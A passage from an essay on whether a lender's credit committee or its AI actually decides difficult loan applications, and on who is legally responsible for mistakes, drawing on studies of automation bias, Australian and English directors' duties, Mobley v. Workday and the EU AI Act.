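The lender could also accept the finding and let the AI decide, on the grounds that human involvement can make decisions worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the better of the two, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. When the person was better, adding the AI raised it by 0.46.

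*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. People treat the AI's advice as new evidence even when it rests on facts they already know. For example, if a loan officer is worried about an applicant's low income and the AI recommends refusal mostly because of that income, the officer counts it twice. In the model, a person who combined the information perfectly would always add something, but once the AI is good enough, it does better alone than with a person who counts evidence twice.

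But these averages come from particular people, systems and years. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. The Dane County algorithm would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank in which bankers had the final say over AI investment advice. It did not find the wasteful overriding that critics had feared. Khoei (2025) shows that automated car lending, the setting of the strongest result for algorithms, became much worse relative to human underwriters during the COVID-19 pandemic, when applicants' data no longer predicted their prospects well.

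The pandemic result is the strongest reason for caution, because a lender that has handed its decisions to an AI may need people to make them again at short notice. But it does not justify keeping a committee that approves loans in 40 seconds. Such a committee would probably have kept following the AI during the pandemic too, while the lender believed that somebody was checking.

A lender that openly delegates decisions to an AI needs the safeguards that suit an automated decision. The law requires some of these, such as telling applicants and letting them contest the result. Beyond that, whoever reviews a challenge should decide it from the file before seeing the AI's recommendation. Experienced loan officers should decide a random sample of applications every month without the AI's advice, so that the lender notices when the AI's results drift and still has people who can do the work. The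 lender could also approve a small random share of the applications that the AI narrowly declined, with a cap on the amount, to learn how many of those refusals were mistakes. It should write down in advance what would return the decisions to people, such as a set rise in early missed payments.

For this lender, open delegation fits the routine applications best, since the committee adds little measurable value there. Decisions on the difficult ones depend on how much risk the lender wants to take, and the AI has been deciding that case by case. The committee could take over that decision by voting first on the four difficult applications each week, or it could set the level of risk in a written policy and let the AI apply it.

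## Assigning responsibility when the AI is found to decide

The auditor has found that the AI decided the lender's difficult applications. Suppose the AI misread one applicant's payslip, the committee followed its recommendation to refuse her, and she had to pay £3,000 more to borrow elsewhere. The finding does not settle who should answer for the mistake, because the law often holds people responsible for things they did not do. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's careless driving.

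### Why an AI cannot be a shadow director

In the 2026 Harold Ford lecture at Melbourne Law School, Chief Justice Bell concluded that an AI cannot be a shadow director in Australia. A company can be one because Australian legislation counts companies, but not software, as persons. He then asked whether it makes sense to exempt an AI that has real influence over a company.

A court can order a shadow director to pay compensation or ban him from running companies, but neither penalty would work on an AI counted as a shadow director, because it has no money or career to lose. Holding an AI to a director's standards would matter only if somebody else had to pay when it fell short.

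Bell asked whether responsibility should fall on the provider, the company that uses the AI, or both, and whether it should depend on who controls the system. The provider supplies the data and algorithms for an open system, while the company using a closed one may change the settings and choose the data. In the refused applicant's case, if the lender had configured the AI to refuse anyone with less than a year in their job, the refusal would reflect the lender's choice. A misread payslip looks more like a defect in the provider's product. Bell, a sitting judge who might have to decide such a case, left the question open.

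### The people who sign

The committee members are obvious candidates for responsibility, because they could have rejected the advice and their names are on the decision. Australian law sets a high standard for company directors in that position. In ASIC v Healey (2011), the corporate regulator sued directors of the Centro property group over accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on managers and outside auditors, but they knew enough about the group's debts to notice the mistake. Justice Middleton accepted that directors can delegate the preparation of accounts, but held that they must take "a diligent and intelligent interest" in the information they have, understand it, and make further enquiries where it calls for them.

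ASIC v Bekier (2026), which concerned the casino group Star, is the first Australian judgment to discuss directors' own use of AI. Justice Lee saw nothing inherently wrong with directors using AI to navigate long board papers, but he warned against relying on AI summaries instead of reading the papers carefully. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) quotes his conclusion that technology "cannot displace judgment". Lee also said that directors cannot use the volume of information they receive as an excuse. His remarks on AI were not necessary to the result, so other courts need not follow them, but they are consistent with Healey.

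Lee also restated an older rule that resembles the last requirement of the lender's test. Directors can rely on managers' information and advice without checking it, unless they know, or with ordinary care would have known, facts that make this unsafe. Applied to an AI, the rule would excuse someone who followed a recommendation on a file with nothing wrong in it, but not someone who followed it when a payslip in the file showed half the income. But directors cannot count on courts to extend the rule to software. Petrin points out that the statutes protecting directors who rely on professionals and experts do not cover AI tools.

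Australian directors also cannot solve the problem by delegating to the AI. The Corporations Act lets a board delegate its powers to a committee of directors, a single director, an employee or "any other person", and an AI is none of these. If the board delegates to an employee who then uses an AI, the directors are responsible for what the employee does unless they reasonably believed that the employee would act properly and was reliable and competent. Bell asks whether the employee must be competent at the task, at using AI, or at both. He also asks whether the board has in effect delegated to the AI, which the Act does not allow, if the employee simply has the AI do the work.

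If the lender were Australian, its directors might have been able to rely on this protection before the audit. Now they know that the committee catches only 30 per cent of planted flaws, so they would struggle to call the committee reliable unless they changed something. The risk of losing the protection gives boards a reason not to commission an audit. But in Daniels v Anderson (1995), the New South Wales Court of Appeal endorsed the principle that directors cannot shut their eyes to misconduct and then claim that they had no duty to look.

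British directors have an express duty to exercise independent judgment, which Petrin thinks they might breach by relying too heavily on AI. Members of a credit committee may not be directors. If they are ordinary employees, they answer mainly to their employer, and a refused applicant would normally bring any claim against the lender.

Holding signatories responsible gives them a reason to read the file, which is the best argument for doing so. But it also means blaming some who could not have prevented the mistake.

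### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper, Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Accounts of the crash tended to focus on the pilots' mistakes, although routine reliance on automation had left them with little practice at flying in such conditions.

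Elish warns against blaming people for what they could not control. This seems to conflict with the Australian rule that directors must not act "blindly at the direction of another person", which makes people responsible for what they did not try to control. An investigator can apply both by finding out what the person could have done.

The planted flaws provide some of that evidence. Blaming the members for flaws that were too hard for them to catch even without advice would put them in the moral crumple zone. But they also missed about 20 they could have caught. In most of the misses, nobody who voted with the AI had opened the document that contradicted it, which looks much more like acting blindly.

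Responsibility also depends on the members' workload. Suppose the lender allows each member two hours a week for 20 applications, or six minutes per file. Each file takes 20 minutes to read, so nobody could read them all. But a member could read the four difficult files in 80 minutes and spend two and a half minutes on each of the other 16. A member who approved difficult applications in 70 seconds each would therefore still have to explain why. If the lender allowed only one hour, a member would not have time to read even the difficult files, and most of the blame would belong to whoever set the schedule.

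Automation bias makes some failures predictable even when members have enough time. A member who misses flaws that colleagues catch may be careless, but if a whole committee does 50 percentage points worse with flawed advice than with none, the organisation probably designed the review badly, and replacing the members would be unlikely to fix it.

English law sets a demanding test for this kind of personal failure. In Madoff Securities v Raven (2013), Mr Justice Popplewell said that directors breach their duty if they let a dominant colleague bamboozle or manipulate them into totally abandoning their responsibilities. Bell thinks AI can also bamboozle people because it appears self-confident. But a committee that rejects 12 of 40 flawed recommendations has not totally abandoned its responsibilities, so finding that the AI decides would not by itself prove this kind of breach.

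### The organisation that deployed the AI

The lender bought the AI, decided how the committee would use it and set the members' workload. It also collects the interest on the loans, keeps the records and can switch the system off. It is therefore in the best position to prevent mistakes and to pay for them.

Courts already tend to focus on the organisation's conduct. Petrin reviews cases on harm from AI and finds that courts examine how an organisation designed the system, controlled it or delegated to it, rather than whether the AI itself acted wrongfully. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for incorrect information that its website's chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The lender's position is weaker than Air Canada's, because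 its own committee adopted the AI's recommendation.

An organisation that promises human judgment also has to make sure its staff provide it. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider an algorithm's risk score in sentencing as long as the score stayed advisory and a human made the final decision. A lender might defend its system on the same grounds, but the auditor's finding would undermine that defence for difficult applications.

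The applicant may still struggle to prove fault. According to Petrin, a company in Britain or Canada is generally liable outside contract only if the law can attribute a person's wrong to it. The exception is strict liability, where the claimant need not prove fault. If the lender had tested the AI properly and given the committee enough time, and nobody could have caught the misread payslip, no person would have done anything wrong and there might be nothing to attribute to the lender. Petrin expects such gaps to be rare, because investigators can usually trace harm to a failure in design, testing, selection or supervision. At this lender, they could trace it to the committee's hurried reviews.

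### The provider

A provider is usually a company, so the rule that prevents an AI from being a shadow director does not exclude its provider. Under Deverell, a claimant does not have to prove that the sender of a message expected obedience. A claimant could therefore argue that the AI's recommendations are communications from the provider, sent through its software, and that the directors habitually follow them.

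The argument has two weaknesses. First, the provider normally knows nothing about the particular application or what its system recommended, so it is hard to call the recommendation the provider's direction. Second, shadow director law concerns the people who direct a company, and a credit committee is not the board. In Buzzle, Apple's influence over executives did not show that the directors were accustomed to following Apple. The claim would be stronger if the AI advised the board itself, and if the provider's staff watched how the directors responded and adjusted the system to steer them.

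The law's treatment of lenders and professional advisers gives the provider little protection. The provider has less bargaining power than a bank, although a company that has dismissed its analysts may struggle without the system. If the provider's contract disclaims responsibility for the recommendations, the provider also lacks the accountability that justifies a law firm's exemption.

Bell also asks whether a provider could be liable as an accessory to a director's breach of duty. An accessory generally needs to know the facts that make up the breach, and a provider with thousands of customers will seldom know how carefully each one reviews its advice. The provider would know more if the lender sent it the audit. Bell adds that claims against foreign providers may raise complex questions about which country's courts can hear them.

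Negligence and product liability are more promising routes. Petrin reports that a US court found that Google and Character Technologies owed a duty of care when they released a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. OpenAI, however, defeated a defamation claim over false statements ChatGPT generated. Petrin observes that courts in such cases consider warnings and the care a developer took to reduce errors. A provider could similarly point to an instruction that a human must check every recommendation. The defence would be weaker if the provider's own usage data showed customers approving recommendations in 40 seconds.

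### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of a provider's responsibility is a US hiring case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. He got none of them, and says the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that US anti-discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer, so a vendor that takes over part of the hiring may itself be liable.

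In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue that the tools had a discriminatory effect. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that employers had delegated the work of advancing and rejecting candidates to Workday. On the facts alleged, its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying the employers' criteria by rote. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, and did not find that the software had made the decisions.

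An agent normally acts under the control of a principal, but employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise the software as it runs. Workday might therefore be an independent contractor instead. Chang, who favours vendor liability, replies that a principal needs only the right to control an agent, even if it seldom uses that right. Employers can switch off features, audit the results, override individual decisions or end the contract.

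Chang's reply may be enough to make Workday an agent, but it doesn't show who makes the decisions, because an employer can have the right to override every result while its recruiters never do so. Under shadow director law, a person is responsible because he directs the people in charge, whereas under the agency theory Workday would be responsible because the people in charge gave it some of their work. The agency theory fits AI providers better, since nobody has to prove that the provider instructed a board. But it depends on the wording of particular US statutes, and Petrin cautions that it may not apply outside discrimination law.

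In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to bring their age claims together, which required Mobley to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes a Workday filing that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its software, but Chang describes 1.1 billion as the number of applications processed. Neither account gives the number that the AI features rejected without a human decision. In June 2026 Lin also let nationwide claims under a California discrimination law proceed, according to Miller's *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (2026).

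On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. It argues that the court would have to decide job by job whether it was an agent, because each employer's staff decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

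One of Workday's arguments is a rough version of the experiment in which the lender's auditor withheld advice. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most job applications fail anyway. If employers without the features rejected 98 of every 100 applicants and employers with them rejected 99, the features would have halved an applicant's chances, yet nearly everyone in both groups would report a rejection.

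### Making the AI a legal person

Legislators could instead make the AI responsible by giving it legal personality, as they have done for companies. The refused applicant could then sue the AI without having to prove which human was at fault. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", and some scholars still support the idea.

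Petrin accepts that the law could make an AI a legal person but thinks this is best avoided. Legislators would have to define the AI's rights, its duties and what counts as its state of mind, and find a way to punish it. More seriously, the people behind the AI could use it to avoid liability. Suppose the provider gave its AI £10,000 and made it legally responsible for its own mistakes. If those mistakes cost applicants £500,000, the applicants would recover 2% of their losses while the provider kept its fees. Compulsory insurance would help, but legislators could require the provider or the lender to insure without making the AI a person.

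Petrin prefers to treat the AI as an agent in law if a genuine gap in responsibility appears, so that its acts count as those of the company that uses it. Such a gap would arise where everyone took reasonable care but the AI still caused unforeseeable harm, or where an offence requires intent or knowledge that no human had. He rejects blanket strict liability for AI because the risks vary so much between uses, although he thinks it might suit some.

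### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for human oversight between providers and deployers. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. This category does not cover loans to companies. For other sensitive uses, the Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, but not systems that profile people. The provider of a credit-scoring system would therefore gain little by calling it advisory.

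The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. This lender would need to keep them longer, because its auditor needs a full year of records. Deployers that use a high-risk system to help make decisions about individuals must disclose this to those individuals, who can in many cases ask for an explanation of the AI's role.

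These duties mostly concern whether people can oversee the AI. A trained committee with full authority to refuse might meet many of them and still approve difficult loans in 70 seconds. The requirement for support gives a regulator some grounds to object to an impossible workload, but the Act does not require anything like the planted-flaw test.

The Act originally set these high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender should check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

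### Two proposals for reform

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, argue that the Act should change how courts think about boards, even though it does not regulate them directly. Courts normally avoid second-guessing directors' business decisions because they assume the directors exercised judgment. Montagnani and Passador would have courts keep deferring when AI informs the directors' judgment, but not when AI replaces it. They would expect a board to show how it engaged with the AI, for example through records of its deliberations or procedures for dealing with strange outputs, but they propose no new duties.

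Petrin expects human judgment to matter less as AI improves, and doubts that it will always be wise to keep a human "decider". He would make companies responsible for using AI safely even if nobody can identify an individual's mistake. Some US courts already come close to this by combining the actions or knowledge of several employees. Managers would answer mainly for the quality of the company's systems and controls, and much less for their own part in a decision.

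Petrin's proposal is better for the refused applicant. She could claim against the lender without having to show which of the five members should have opened the payslip, and the members would be less likely to end up in the moral crumple zone. The risk is that nobody feels personally responsible for reading the files. Montagnani and Passador's approach keeps that responsibility on directors, but it depends heavily on records, which a board can produce without thinking. They recognise this danger and borrow the sociologist Michael Power's phrase "rituals of verification" for checks that prove little. A court that adopted their approach should give more weight to results such as the committee's catch rate than to the length of its minutes.

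The proposals are compatible if they govern different relationships. The lender could answer to applicants for every decision, whether a person or the AI made it, while individuals answer to the lender for failures they could have avoided.

### Who answers for what

The table applies this division to each finding the auditor might reach. It is a suggested policy for the lender, and a court could allocate liability differently. In every row, the lender deals with the applicant first, and can then seek a contribution from the provider or discipline an employee if the evidence justifies it.

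| Finding | Committee members | Lender and its board | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The humans decide | Their own reasoning and mistakes | All decisions, and the members' training and workload | Defects in the AI, such as misread documents |
| Shared: the humans have a working veto | Using the veto when the file gives them reason | The level of risk in the AI's advice, and keeping the veto practical to use | Defects, and honest information about the AI's limits |
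| Shared: the AI controls the facts | How they weigh the facts | Having someone check the AI's facts against the documents | Errors in the facts that the AI supplies |
| The AI decides | Failures to look, if they had the time, skill and authority | All decisions, any claim that humans made them, and correcting the review | Defects, and risks it knew about from the way customers used the AI |
| No finding, as for routine applications | Specific failures that the lender can prove | All decisions, and proving any claim that human review is a safeguard | Defects, and the records that further tests require |
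| The lender openly delegates to the AI | The appeals and sample cases they decide themselves | All decisions, the AI's settings, and a real route of appeal | Defects, and warning of updates that could change results |
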